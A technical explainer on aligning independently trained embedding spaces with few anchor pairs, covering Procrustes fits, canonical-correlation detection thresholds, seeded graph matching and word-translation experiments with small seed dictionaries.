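# How few anchor points suffice to align independently trained representation spaces

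## What anchors do when two embedding spaces are aligned

Machine-learning models turn their inputs into lists of numbers called embeddings. Two models trained separately produce incompatible embeddings, even when they have learned much the same things. Embedding alignment means finding a function that translates one model's embeddings into the other's. Engineers use it to translate words between languages, combine parts of different neural networks, search images by text and keep old databases usable after a model changes. Most methods start from anchors, which are items whose embeddings are known in both models. The number of anchors matters because somebody has to supply each one, such as a translator who knows both languages or a radiologist who describes a scan.

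### Similar distances, different coordinates

An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model assigns to an input such as a word, a photograph or a molecule. The numbers are the coordinates of a point in an embedding space, which usually has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Training places similar inputs close together. Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026), in *SEMASIA*, collected embeddings from about 1,700 vision models. In the model they examined most closely, flower photographs from two separate image collections fell into the same region.

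The coordinates are largely an accident of training. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, imagines two equally accurate image classifiers. One represents a Persian cat with 512 numbers beginning 0.82, −0.34, 0.91, and the other with 2,048 numbers beginning −0.47, 0.65, −0.23. Even a single design gives different coordinates each time it is trained. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, repeatedly trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, on pictures of handwritten digits. They limited it to two numbers per picture so that they could plot the whole space on a page. The plots differed from run to run, but the distances between the digits stayed about the same.

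*When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez et al., 2025) points out that the usual training objectives depend only on distances or dot products between vectors. Rotating or reflecting the whole space changes neither, so the objective keeps the same value. The orientation therefore depends on the random starting weights and the order of the data, and it can differ between independently trained models.

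*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) examines how nearly two real models differ by a rotation alone. It compares models that different groups trained, on different data, to match images with text. The researchers measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated directions. For the same image in two models, it was near zero. It rose to between 0.8 and 0.9 after they removed a constant shift and applied one rotation-like map. The match is close, but no rotation removes the remaining difference.

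With some training methods, independently trained spaces can differ in more than orientation. *Social-JEPA* (2026) considers models that learn by predicting the embedding of one part of an input from the embedding of another. At zero prediction error, applying any invertible linear map to the embeddings leaves the objective unchanged, even if the map stretches the space. A rotation may therefore not be enough to align two such models.

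### Maps and anchors in the plane

An anchor can be a word and its translation, an image and its caption, or one photograph passed through two models. Since it always consists of two matching points, the literature also calls it a pair. The function that carries vectors from one space into the other is the alignment map, and it usually belongs to one of three families:

- An orthogonal map is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. It keeps all lengths and angles. As a matrix W it satisfies WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged and I is the matrix that changes nothing.
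- A linear map is multiplication by any matrix, so it can also stretch and shear the space.
- An affine map is a linear map followed by a shift.

To see what anchors contribute, suppose that models A and B each place many items in a plane, centred on the origin, and that B's plane is A's rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise. Three of the items are as follows.

| Item | Position in A | Position in B | A's point after the rotation | A's point after the mirror map |
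|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| car | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |

Without an anchor, every rotation and every reflection is a candidate. If "cat" is an anchor, the map must send (1, 0) to (0, 1). Exactly two orthogonal maps do this: the quarter-turn, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), and a mirror map, which sends (x, y) to (y, x). They agree only on the line through "cat" and the origin. Adding "dog" as a second anchor rules out the mirror map, which sends "dog" to (0.6, 0.8) instead of (−0.6, 0.8). A second anchor at (−1, 0) would not have ruled out either map, since both send that point to (0, −1).

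The mirror problem also occurs in real data. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) aligned photographs, sounds and medical scans to text without anchors in *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*. On four datasets, their method often returned a mirrored map, even after they artificially enlarged the directions along which the two spaces vary together.

An orthogonal map of the plane has one free angle and may include a reflection, whereas a linear map has four free parameters and an affine map has six. Each anchor gives two equations, so a linear map of the plane needs two anchors and an affine map needs three. The next section repeats this count for spaces of realistic size.

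Extra freedom also lets a map fit the errors in its anchors. Suppose B had placed "dog" at (−0.5, 0.9), an error of 0.14. A linear map through "cat" and "dog" reproduces both anchors exactly but misses "car" by 0.19. The best orthogonal map cannot fit both anchors exactly. It rotates by 86 degrees instead of 90 and misses "car" by only 0.07.

Experiments also support using an orthogonal map. Maystre and colleagues trained a film recommender on successive batches of ratings and tested whether a newer version, once aligned with an older one, could still find each film's 100 most similar films. The orthogonal map did better than the linear one. Gupta and colleagues fitted maps on images and found that linear and non-linear maps agreed more closely with the target model on images than the orthogonal map did, but worked badly on text, where the orthogonal map worked well. An orthogonal map cannot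 stretch a space, however, so it aligns two spaces less well when they differ by a stretch.

### The Procrustes fit

With real data no orthogonal map hits every anchor exactly, so the practical task is to find the one that comes closest overall. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and Peter Schönemann published a closed-form solution in 1966. Let the columns of X be the anchors' vectors in the first space and the columns of Y their partners in the second, in the same order. The fit then takes four steps:

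1. Scale every vector to length 1, subtract the mean of its own space, and scale again.
2. Form the cross-covariance M = YXᵀ. This is the sum, over all anchors, of each target vector multiplied by its source vector laid out as a row.
3. Take the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ, which writes M as an orthogonal map, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another orthogonal map. The stretch factors on the diagonal of Σ are the singular values, and none is negative.
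4. Drop the stretch and set W = UVᵀ.

The recipe works because an orthogonal W doesn't change the lengths of the source vectors, so minimising the total squared distance between WX and Y is the same as maximising the sum of the dot products between each mapped anchor and its partner. That sum equals the sum of the singular values, each multiplied by the corresponding diagonal entry of UᵀWV. That matrix is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the sum is largest when all the diagonal entries equal 1. Then UᵀWV = I, which gives W = UVᵀ. Some authors store items as rows instead of columns. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) does this, so it decomposes XᵀY and multiplies by the map from the right, but the geometry is the same.

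In the example, the anchors "cat" and "dog" give an M with rows (−0.48, −0.36) and (1.64, 0.48). Its singular values are 1.8 and 0.2, and UVᵀ is exactly the quarter-turn. With "cat" alone, the singular values are 1 and 0. The zero corresponds to the mirror ambiguity. The anchors contain no information along that direction, so either sign fits equally well, and the software returns one arbitrarily. A small singular value such as 0.2 is less serious, but a modest error in the anchors can still flip or tilt the map in that direction.

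Centring in step 1 needs care when anchors are few. If the mean comes from the anchors alone, two anchors always end up on opposite sides of the origin. "Cat" and "dog" would move to (0.1, −0.3) and (−0.1, 0.3), on one line through the origin, which would bring back the mirror ambiguity. Sun and colleagues avoid this by computing each space's mean from its unpaired training data, the items whose partners in the other space are unknown. After the fit, Gupta and colleagues add the target space's mean back to the mapped vectors. They found that centring mainly improved the agreement of individual vectors and hardly affected whether an item landed in the right class.

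When the two spaces have different numbers of dimensions, a rectangular version of the same formula places the smaller space inside the larger one without distorting it.

### Determining the map or starting a search

The alignments described so far use direct fitting, which computes the alignment map from the anchors alone. The anchors must therefore determine the map in every direction that matters. In any direction they don't cover, the map stays arbitrary, however much other data is available.

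Unpaired data can greatly reduce the need for anchors. If "cat" is the only anchor in the plane example, but B's other points are visible without labels, the shapes of the two point clouds are enough to identify the right map. The quarter-turn puts A's remaining points exactly on points in B, whereas the mirror map puts "dog" at (0.6, 0.8) and "car" at (0.8, −0.6), where B has no points. The second anchor is therefore unnecessary. In principle, the first anchor is unnecessary too, because the three points sit at unequal angles and only one orthogonal map takes A's set onto B's. Alignment from unpaired data alone is called zero-pair alignment.

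A computer can try every angle in the plane, but not in hundreds of dimensions, where Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) note in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* that random starting points give little signal. A few anchors can supply a better start. Self-learning computes a rough map from them, uses it to guess more pairs, refits the map on those guesses and repeats. The anchors only have to make the first guesses good enough for later rounds to improve on, so they need not determine the final map.

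Unlike direct fitting, self-learning requires the clouds to have similar shapes that are lopsided enough to rule out wrong maps. If B's points had been symmetrical about the vertical axis, the mirror map would have fitted as well as the true one. Simple summaries of the data always have this kind of symmetry. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that when two embedding spaces are rescaled to vary equally in all directions, the means and covariances of unpaired data cannot reveal the rotation between them. Only finer features of the clouds, such as a longer tail on one side, can reveal it.

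Kordes and Dorent (2026), in *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport*, raise a related objection to a method that uses pairs only to settle an ambiguity between two spaces with similar structure. When the similarity is weak, a few pairs provide little information for recovering it. Success with five anchors therefore need not contradict a result that several hundred are needed, because the five may have been used to start a search, while the several hundred had to determine the whole map.

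### Scoring an alignment

To test an alignment, researchers map items not used in the fit and find their nearest neighbours in the target space. Top-1 accuracy is the share of items whose nearest neighbour is the true partner. Recall at k is the share whose true partner is among the k nearest. FOSCTTM, short for "fraction of samples closer than the true match", is the share of wrong candidates that lie closer to a mapped item than its true partner does, averaged over all items. It is 0 for a perfect alignment and 0.5 for random matching.

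The mirror map from the example shows how far these scores can diverge. If we score all three items, including the anchor "cat", then "cat" and "car" still have their true partners as nearest neighbours, but "dog" lands closer to B's "cat" than to B's "dog". Top-1 accuracy is 2/3, recall at 2 is 1, and FOSCTTM is 1/6, or about 0.17.

Scores also depend on the number of candidates. Kordes and Dorent test on 400 pairs, so random guessing gives a recall at 10 of 2.5 percent; with 5,000 candidates it would give 0.2 percent. FOSCTTM does not shift with the number of candidates in this way, but a low value can make a coarse alignment look better than it is. Schnaus and colleagues validate on 40,504 images, where a FOSCTTM of 0.01 would mean that about 400 wrong candidates, on average, lie closer than the right one. The criterion for top-1 accuracy can also be loose. Gupta and colleagues count a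 match as correct if it belongs to the right class, which is much easier than finding the exact partner.

All these scores depend on nearest neighbours, which is a problem in high dimensions because a few points, called hubs, are the nearest neighbours of very many others, while some points are the nearest neighbours of almost none. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) attributes this partly to position, since points near the centre of the data are comparatively close to all the others. *NeighborRetr* (2025) measures hubness by counting how often each image appears among the 15 nearest neighbours of the text queries.

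Hubs produce false matches because a nearest-neighbour search treats each query separately. The same hub can be matched with a hundred captions, and in up to ninety-nine of those cases it pushes the true partner down the list. A common remedy is cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS). As *MINER* (2026) describes it, CSLS subtracts from each pair's similarity score the average similarity of both points to their own nearest neighbours, which lowers the scores of points that are close to many others.

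Kordes and Dorent measured how much hubs hurt retrieval on their 400 image-caption pairs, keeping the similarity scores fixed and changing only the matching rule. Plain nearest-neighbour search reached a recall at 10 of 0.67 from image to text and 0.64 from text to image. CSLS raised this to roughly 0.76. A rule that prevents hubs from dominating by giving every candidate the same total share of matches reached 0.80 in both directions. Hubs do further harm in self-learning, because their false matches are used as anchors in the next fit. Schnaus and colleagues guard against this by allowing each point only one match per round.

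## What mathematics says about the number of anchors

In the plane, two anchors were enough for an orthogonal or a linear map, and an affine map needed three. In any number of dimensions, the same reasoning gives roughly one anchor per dimension if the anchors are exact and there is no other information, which means hundreds or thousands for most models. Noise raises that number, though unpaired data can reduce it, sometimes to a handful.

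### Exact anchors

Suppose an orthogonal map carries one d-dimensional space exactly onto another. Anchors are independent if none of their vectors is a weighted sum of the others. Any d independent anchors determine the map, because every other vector is a weighted sum of the anchors and must go to the same weighted sum of their partners. With d − 1 independent anchors, one direction perpendicular to them all remains undetermined. The map preserves lengths and angles, so it can send that direction only to one of two opposite directions. This is the mirror ambiguity again, and it disappears if we know that the map is a pure rotation.

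In d dimensions, fewer than d − 1 independent anchors leave a continuous range of possible orthogonal maps. An orthogonal map has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, one rotation angle for each pair of axes. If n independent anchors fix the map on the n dimensions they span, the map can still be any orthogonal map on the other d − n dimensions, which leaves (d − n)(d − n − 1)/2 free parameters.

Word vectors often have 300 dimensions, and some word-translation experiments have succeeded with only 25 pairs. For these numbers the count is as follows.

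| Map in 300 dimensions | Free parameters | Undetermined after 25 anchors | Anchors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 44,850 | 37,675 | 300, or 299 up to a reflection |
| Linear | 90,000 | 82,500 | 300 |
| Affine | 90,300 | 82,800 | 301 |

For the orthogonal map, the first anchor determines 299 parameters, the second 298, and the 25th 275. Together, the 25 anchors determine 7,175 parameters, or 16 percent. Later anchors determine fewer because the map preserves their lengths and their angles to the earlier anchors. This is why an orthogonal map needs as many anchors as a linear one, despite having about half as many parameters.

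The fitted map then sends most new items to almost random places. A vector in a random direction has, on average, 25/300 of its squared length in the dimensions that the anchors span. The map places this part correctly and rotates the rest arbitrarily, so the cosine similarity between the mapped vector and its true partner averages only about 0.08. Words closely related to an anchor are mapped more accurately, because more of their length lies in the spanned dimensions. Direct fitting from 25 pairs still cannot explain good translation of a whole vocabulary, but the successful experiments also used the unpaired words.

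Like an affine map, a rotation combined with a shift needs an extra anchor to fix the shift. *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (2015) describes this problem for methods that reconstruct point positions from distances alone. Distances do not determine where the whole set lies or which way it faces, so these methods use a few points with known coordinates as anchors. They subtract the anchors' mean from each set and then compute a Procrustes fit. As in the plane, subtracting the anchors' own mean reduces the maximum number of dimensions they can span by one, so 25 anchors span at most 24 dimensions.

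### Fewer dimensions

The number d in these counts can be smaller than the full length of the vectors, because items often vary mainly along a smaller number of directions, k. The usual way to find these directions from unpaired data is principal component analysis. It finds the direction along which a space's items vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. If the top k components of one space correspond as a group to the top k of the other, k independent anchors fix the orthogonal map between them. With k = 25, that map has 300 parameters, and the 25 word pairs would determine them all.

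Sun and colleagues first reduced the features of medical scans and of the accompanying reports to 64 principal components each, which they computed without using scan-report pairs. An orthogonal map between 64-dimensional spaces has 2,016 parameters. Maystre and colleagues studied text models trained with a "Matryoshka" method, which packs most of the meaning into the leading coordinates. They found that the orthogonal map between two such models typically matched the first 16 to 32 coordinates of one with the first 16 to 32 of the other.

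In the ideal case where one space is an exact rotation of the other and no two principal components have equal variance, a single anchor can be enough to align the two spaces. Their principal components can be matched in order of variance, which leaves only the sign of each component unknown. The anchor determines every sign, provided it has a non-zero coordinate along every component.

Real spaces fall short of this ideal. When two components have nearly the same variance, a small difference between the datasets can swap or mix them. Rescaling the spaces to vary equally in all directions removes the order of the components. The directions with the most variance may also be the wrong ones to keep. On the scans, the directions shared with the reports held only a small part of the variance. If a projection discards a shared direction, no number of anchors can recover it.

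### The detection threshold

Real pairs never match exactly. A caption leaves out most of an image, and a scan contains detail that its report does not mention. Statisticians describe this with a signal-plus-noise model, in which a few shared factors influence both spaces and each space adds variation of its own. The task is then to find the directions that carry the shared factors.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is the classical method. It finds one direction in each space so that the items' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats the search, requiring each new pair of directions to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The correlations it finds are called canonical correlations. They would be correct with unlimited paired items, but they are too high with few, because CCA picks the best match among an enormous number of candidate directions.

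The effect is extreme when there are fewer than 2d pairs. The positions of n paired items along one direction form a list of n numbers. The lists from all directions in a d-dimensional space form a d-dimensional family, and the other space gives a second d-dimensional family. If 2d exceeds n, the two families must share a nonzero list, so some direction in one space correlates perfectly with some direction in the other, even if the data are pure noise.

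Beyond 2d pairs, the spurious correlations shrink gradually. Their squares fill a continuous band whose upper end, the bulk edge, approaches 4c(1 − c), where c = d/n. A shared direction is visible only if it rises above this edge. Bao, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors*, proved exactly when that happens for Gaussian data. Let r be the square of a direction's true canonical correlation. If both spaces have d dimensions, the direction separates from the band when r > c/(1 − c). Replacing c by d/n and solving for n gives the detection threshold:

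n* = d(1 + 1/r).

The theorem requires n above 2d and a small, fixed number of shared directions. It describes the limit in which d and n grow in a constant ratio, so it is approximate for any actual dataset. Above the threshold, the squared sample correlation approaches r(1 − c + c/r)², and below the threshold it approaches the bulk edge, as the largest squared correlation would for completely unrelated data.

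Take d = 64, as in the scan experiments. The two strongest shared directions there had correlations of 0.87 and 0.73. A correlation of 0.87 gives r = 0.757 and a threshold of about 149 pairs, while 0.73 gives about 184. A weak correlation of 0.25 has r = 0.0625, so n* is 64 × 17, or 1,088 pairs. The formulas also predict what an analyst would see at different sample sizes:

| Pairs | Largest spurious correlation | True 0.87 appears as | True 0.73 appears as | True 0.25 appears as |
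|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.933 | 0.959 | 0.935 | hidden |
| 400 | 0.733 | 0.915 | 0.832 | hidden |
| 1,600 | 0.392 | 0.881 | 0.756 | 0.400 |

With 200 pairs, unrelated data would show a top correlation of 0.93, which most people would take for a strong result. The direction with a true correlation of 0.73 has crossed its threshold, but its measured correlation is only 0.002 above the spurious ones. At this sample size, chance moves the top correlation by several times that amount, so a safe margin requires more than n* pairs. Sun and colleagues also compared the top correlation with the values they got from shuffling the pairs 100 times.

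A simulation by Bao and colleagues shows a direction disappearing in this way. They drew 5,000 observations of two Gaussian vectors, one with 500 dimensions and the other with 1,000, and repeated this 1,000 times. The true squared correlations were 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.16. The sample estimates of the first three were near 0.66, 0.60 and 0.54. The fourth was just below the critical value of 0.17, and its estimate was near 0.50, the bulk edge.

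When the spaces have different dimensions p and q, the condition becomes (n − p)(n − q) > pq/r², and n must exceed p + q. Reducing the dimension of only one space therefore does little to lower the number of pairs needed. For a correlation of 0.87, two 64-dimensional spaces need about 149 pairs, but a 64-dimensional and a 1,000-dimensional space need about 1,107.

The original proof relies on a special symmetry of Gaussian data. In *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors with finite rank correlations*, Ma and Yang (2021) obtained the same threshold for other distributions, as long as the noise and the shared factors have independent entries with finite fourth moments, a condition that rules out very frequent extreme values. Their result also covers correlations that are close to each other or to the threshold.

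### The threshold on real features

Neural network features may not meet these assumptions. Sun and colleagues found them to be strongly non-Gaussian. Depending on the model, 75 to 100 percent of the leading image components had tails outside the range expected of Gaussian data. The team therefore tested the formulas directly in 2,550 settings, combining 15 scan encoders with five sizes of a language model and two of its layers, and varying the dimension from 16 to 128 and the number of pairs from 100 to 1,600. In each setting, they compared the predicted and observed values of the three largest squared sample correlations. The median error was 0.016.

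The formulas did about as well elsewhere. Median errors were between 0.008 and 0.030 on two collections of photographs, one of sounds, one of chest radiographs and a second set of CT scans, and with seven further text models. The formulas predicted the number of detectable directions less accurately. On the main CT data, the prediction was within one of the observed number in 71 percent of settings. The theory therefore predicts the strongest correlations better than it predicts how many weak ones a given sample will reveal. For the pair of models that Sun and colleagues finally chose, it put the thresholds of the nine shared directions between 145 and 1,032 pairs.

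These numbers limit detection by CCA, not every use of anchors. CCA gives the same correlations after any invertible linear map of either space, so it ignores the information in lengths and angles. It also estimates the variation within each space from the pairs alone, even when plenty of unpaired data are available. As a result, even with perfect correlation (r = 1), its threshold is 2d pairs, whereas d exact anchors determine a linear map. With fewer than 2d pairs, CCA finds perfect correlations in any data, so the real ones do not stand out. These thresholds don't directly apply to methods that assume an orthogonal map or learn each space's covariance from unpaired data.

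A map can also be useful before any single direction is detectable. In the scan experiments, a regression fitted on 50 pairs recognised medical findings better than chance, although the detection threshold for even the strongest direction was 145 pairs. The regression penalised large coefficients, which damps low-variance directions, where noise does the most harm. Even above the threshold, where a shared direction is detectable, the estimate of that direction may still be poor.

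### How close a Procrustes fit can come

CCA finds the directions two spaces share. People who fit an orthogonal map usually assume instead that the spaces have nearly the same shape throughout. Maystre and colleagues bounded the error that remains when that assumption is slightly wrong. Their bound depends on δ², the squared difference between two items' dot product in one space and their dot product in the other, averaged over all pairs of items. The best orthogonal map leaves a mean squared distance of at most √(2d) · δ between the mapped items and their counterparts in the other space.

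For vectors of length 1, a squared distance of 2 means unrelated directions, and 0.2 means a cosine similarity of 0.9. In 300 dimensions, the factor √(2d) in the bound is about 24.5, so the dot products would have to agree to within about 0.008 to guarantee an average cosine similarity of 0.9. If they differ by more than about 0.08, the bound exceeds 2 and no longer rules out unrelated directions.

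The bound is this loose because it covers the worst case, and Maystre and colleagues constructed data that reach it. In one dimension, two items share a point in the first space but lie at opposite points in the second. The only orthogonal maps are keeping the sign and flipping it, and each aligns one item but places the other opposite its target. Repeating this along every axis extends the example to any dimension. Across 21 pairs of actual text-embedding models, the remaining distances stayed well below the bound, though they grew with the disagreement in dot products roughly in line with the theory.

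An earlier bound, from *Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration* (2018), depends on how far the data extend in their narrowest direction and becomes weak if they barely extend there. The newer bound does not depend on this extent, and its averaged form does not grow with the number of items. However, the older bound can be tighter when the dot products agree almost perfectly, because it shrinks in proportion to the disagreement, while the newer bound on the overall distance shrinks only with the square root of the disagreement.

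Both bounds show that a good orthogonal map exists for the items whose dot products agree, but neither gives the number of anchors needed to identify it, and a few may not be enough. With 25 exact anchors in 300 dimensions, for example, the dot products among the anchors agree perfectly and the fitted map reproduces all 25, but 37,675 of the map's parameters are still undetermined.

Maystre and colleagues measured how alignment improves with more documents. They aligned pairs of text models with up to 1,024 dimensions, using documents embedded by both models, and then tested whether queries embedded by one model could find documents embedded by the other. The gains levelled off at roughly 10,000 documents, at least about ten times the number of dimensions.

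A rough calculation shows why such a plateau is plausible. Suppose the anchors are spread evenly over all directions and independent noise displaces each partner from its exact position by a mean squared distance of s². When n is well above d, errors in the fitted orthogonal map add about s²d/(2n) to the mean squared distance between a new item of length 1, once mapped, and its partner. At d = 768 and n = 10,000, this is less than 4 percent of s². The rest of the error comes from noise in the new item, which extra anchors can't reduce. An unrestricted linear map adds about twice as much, s²d/n, because it has about twice as many parameters to estimate. It is easy to get 10,000 anchors when both models can process the same text, but when each pair needs a translator or a radiologist, the first few hundred matter far more than the last few thousand.

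### Seeds that spread through a graph

Self-learning uses anchors only to start a search, so we cannot work out how many it needs by counting parameters. The clearest theory of how such a search starts comes from graph matching. A graph is a set of nodes, some joined by edges, such as the members of a social network and their friendships. Given two networks of the same people under different user names, the task is to work out which accounts belong to the same person. A seed is a person whose accounts in both networks are already known, and it corresponds to an anchor.

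The standard model starts from a hidden parent graph with N nodes, in which each possible edge exists with probability p, independently of the others. Each of the two observed graphs keeps every edge of the parent with probability s. Both graphs therefore contain a given edge with probability q = ps². Yartseva and Grossglauser (2013), in *On the Performance of Percolation Graph Matching*, analysed a simple algorithm for this model:

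1. Take a matched pair that has not yet been used. At the start, these are the seeds.
2. Give one mark to every candidate pair made up of a neighbour of its first node and a neighbour of its second.
3. Match any candidate pair that has collected m marks, and rule out all competing candidates for its two nodes.
4. Repeat until no unused matched pair remains.

This works because correct candidates collect marks much faster than wrong ones. A matched pair gives a mark to a correct candidate with probability ps², since one parent edge has to survive twice. A wrong candidate needs two different parent edges to survive once each, so its probability is p²s², smaller by a factor of p.

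The number of seeds has a sharp critical value, which a short calculation explains for m = 2. After the algorithm has used t correct pairs, another correct pair has at least two marks with probability about (tq)²/2, so about N(tq)²/2 new pairs have joined the seeds. The process continues as long as the seeds and new pairs together outnumber the t pairs already used. This surplus is smallest at t = 1/(Nq²), where it is positive only if there are more than 1/(2Nq²) seeds.

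Yartseva and Grossglauser simulated this with 10,000 nodes and an average of 20 edges per node in the parent graph. If each graph keeps 90 percent of the edges, q is 0.00162, the tightest point comes after 38 pairs, and the critical number is 19 seeds. The critical number rises to 31 if the graphs keep 80 percent and to 52 if they keep 70 percent. The simulated transitions came close to these values. They also proved that the change is abrupt in large graphs when m is at least 4 and the graphs are neither too sparse nor too dense. The matching stalls with at most a third more pairs than it started with if the number of seeds is below the critical number, and spreads to almost every node if it is above.

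With 150 seeds, or 0.2 percent of the users, the algorithm also matched most of the nodes that could be matched in a real network of 77,360 users of the website Slashdot. The two versions of the network were again random samples of its edges, each keeping 90 percent.

Better algorithms need fewer seeds. *Graph Matching* (2014) reports that a number of seeds proportional to the logarithm of N contains enough information, in this kind of model, to match two graphs perfectly. In its experiments, five seeds were enough to reverse the ranking of two methods. In *Seeded Graph Matching via Large Neighborhood Statistics*, Mossel and Xu (2018) gave an efficient algorithm that needs a number of seeds logarithmic in N for certain dense graphs. The algorithm compares the seeds found within several steps of each node, whereas earlier methods mostly used direct neighbours. In sparse graphs, where the average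 number of edges per node is at most N^ε for some ε below 1/6, it needs about N^(3ε) seeds.

A number of seeds that grows logarithmically can still be large. For the densest graphs that Mossel and Xu cover, with s = 0.9 and 10,000 nodes, the constants in their theorem give more than 70,000 seeds, which is more than the number of nodes. The guarantee becomes useful only for much larger graphs. The algorithm may work with far fewer seeds than the proof requires, but the theorem does not show that a handful is enough.

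Seeds also cannot replace structure. *Exact Recovery for Seeded Graph Matching* (Fraiman and Nisenzon, 2026) studies graphs in which almost every node is a seed, using a model that also allows two communities with different edge densities. If 9,900 of 10,000 nodes are seeds, the paper's threshold implies that matching the other 100 without error takes an average of about 4.6 common edges (edges that appear in both graphs) per node. With no seeds, it takes about 9.2, so 9,900 seeds only halve the requirement. This is because a node without common edges has nothing to identify it. At an average of 4.6, about 1 percent of nodes have no common edges, or about one of the 100 left to match. When all 10,000 nodes must be matched, the average has to reach about 9.2 before the expected number of nodes without common edges falls to one.

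To apply these ideas to embeddings, one could join each item to its nearest neighbours in each space and match the two resulting graphs. One difference is that edges in the random model are independent, so two people with a common friend are no more likely than others to be friends. In an embedding space, two neighbours of the same item tend to be close to each other. A wrong candidate close to the right one therefore shares many of its neighbours and receives marks almost as quickly. In the simulation with 10,000 nodes, by contrast, correct candidates received marks 500 times as fast as wrong ones.

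Distances within the graph matter too. In a random graph, every node is a few steps from some seed. Yartseva and Grossglauser also tried a geometric graph, with 10,000 points scattered over a square and edges between points less than 0.01 apart. The matching did not spread, and many of its matches were wrong. They suggest that the method needs compact graphs. The experiment is weak evidence about embeddings, however, because its points had only about three neighbours each. Random geometric graphs in the plane need an average of about 4.5 neighbours per node before most nodes join into one connected group, so the matching could hardly spread. Whoever builds a graph of embeddings can choose how many neighbours each item has.

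The theory also assumes that every node has a partner and that the two graphs differ only by independent random losses. When Yartseva and Grossglauser matched email traffic at a university from two different periods, some accounts appeared in only one of them. The algorithm tried to match those accounts as well, which led to more errors. Embedding spaces have the same problem when some images have no fitting caption. Their differences are also often systematic, since whole groups of items can be arranged differently in the two spaces.

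In another respect, embedding spaces are easier to match. A graph has no overall map, so a new match helps only the nodes near it. In an embedding space, one map with a limited number of parameters relates all the items, so a correct new pair improves the map even for items far from any anchor. The critical numbers of seeds for graphs therefore don't carry over to embeddings, which could need more or fewer. Matching may still change abruptly from stalling to spreading, because self-learning also uses its guessed pairs in the next round.

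## Experiments on word translation with small seed dictionaries

Much of the evidence that a few anchors can suffice comes from word translation. Researchers train embeddings for each language separately, then align the two spaces with a seed dictionary, a list of known translations. Between 2013 and 2017, the seed dictionary shrank from 5,000 pairs to 25, and then to none. Later tests on more languages showed that alignment without pairs often fails, while 500 pairs worked for every combination of languages tried.

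### From thousands of pairs to hundreds

Tomas Mikolov, Quoc Le and Ilya Sutskever began this line of research with *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013). They plotted the English words "one" to "five" and their Spanish translations, and found similar patterns that could be aligned by rotation and scaling. They reasoned that the translations of "one" and "four" would be enough to find a map for the other numbers. Two pairs can be enough in a two-dimensional plot, but the full spaces have hundreds of dimensions, and they used 5,000 pairs for a whole vocabulary. They fitted the linear map that minimised the squared distances between the mapped words and their translations, then translated each new word by its nearest neighbour. Neural network classifiers did no better than this map. *Unsupervised Word Mapping Using Structural Similarities in Monolingual Embeddings*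 (2017) reports that a few thousand pairs give a good fit even with noise.

In 2015, Chao Xing and colleagues improved the translations by requiring the map to be orthogonal, which made the Procrustes fit possible. A year later, Ivan Vulić and Anna Korhonen studied which pairs to put in the dictionary, in *On the Role of Seed Lexicons in Learning Bilingual Word Embeddings*. They extracted pairs from matched documents in the two languages and found that several hundred were enough, which is close to the minimum for direct fitting in 300 dimensions.

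Also in 2016, Yuan Zhang and colleagues used only ten word pairs, but for the easier task of labeling words in a new language by part of speech. A map can help with this even if it mistranslates nearly every word. When other researchers later tested the same method on translation with 25 pairs, it found the right word less than 1 percent of the time.

### Self-learning from 25 pairs

In *Learning bilingual word embeddings with (almost) no bilingual data*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2017) showed that a seed dictionary of 25 word pairs could be enough for translation. They aligned English with Italian, German and Finnish, using 300-dimensional embeddings of the 200,000 most frequent words in each language. The training text, mostly from the web, contained 2.8 billion words each for English and Finnish, 1.6 billion for Italian and 0.9 billion for German.

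The known translations came from European Parliament proceedings. For each language pair, the team set aside 1,500 test words, spread evenly over five frequency bands. The 5,000 most frequent of the remaining pairs became the largest seed dictionary. The team shuffled this list once and took its first 2,500 entries, its first 1,000 and so on down to 25, so each dictionary contained all the smaller ones.

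The self-learning algorithm has four steps:

1. Scale every word vector to length 1 and subtract the mean of its language.
2. Compute the Procrustes fit from the current dictionary, which in the first round is the seed dictionary.
3. Map all 200,000 English words into the other space. Pair each one with the word there whose vector has the highest dot product with it.
4. Replace the dictionary with these new pairs and return to step 2. Stop when a round raises the average dot product of the pairs by less than 0.000001.

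A run usually took fewer than 100 rounds, each taking about five minutes on a modest desktop computer. The seed pairs directly affect only the first map, because step 4 overwrites them.

The table gives the top-1 accuracy in percent. Direct fitting here means a single Procrustes fit.

| Languages and method | 5,000 pairs | 25 pairs | Shared numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-Italian, direct fitting | 39.27 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
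| English-Italian, self-learning | 39.67 | 37.27 | 39.40 |
| English-German, direct fitting | 41.87 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| English-German, self-learning | 40.87 | 39.60 | 40.27 |
| English-Finnish, direct fitting | 30.62 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| English-Finnish, self-learning | 28.72 | 28.16 | 26.47 |

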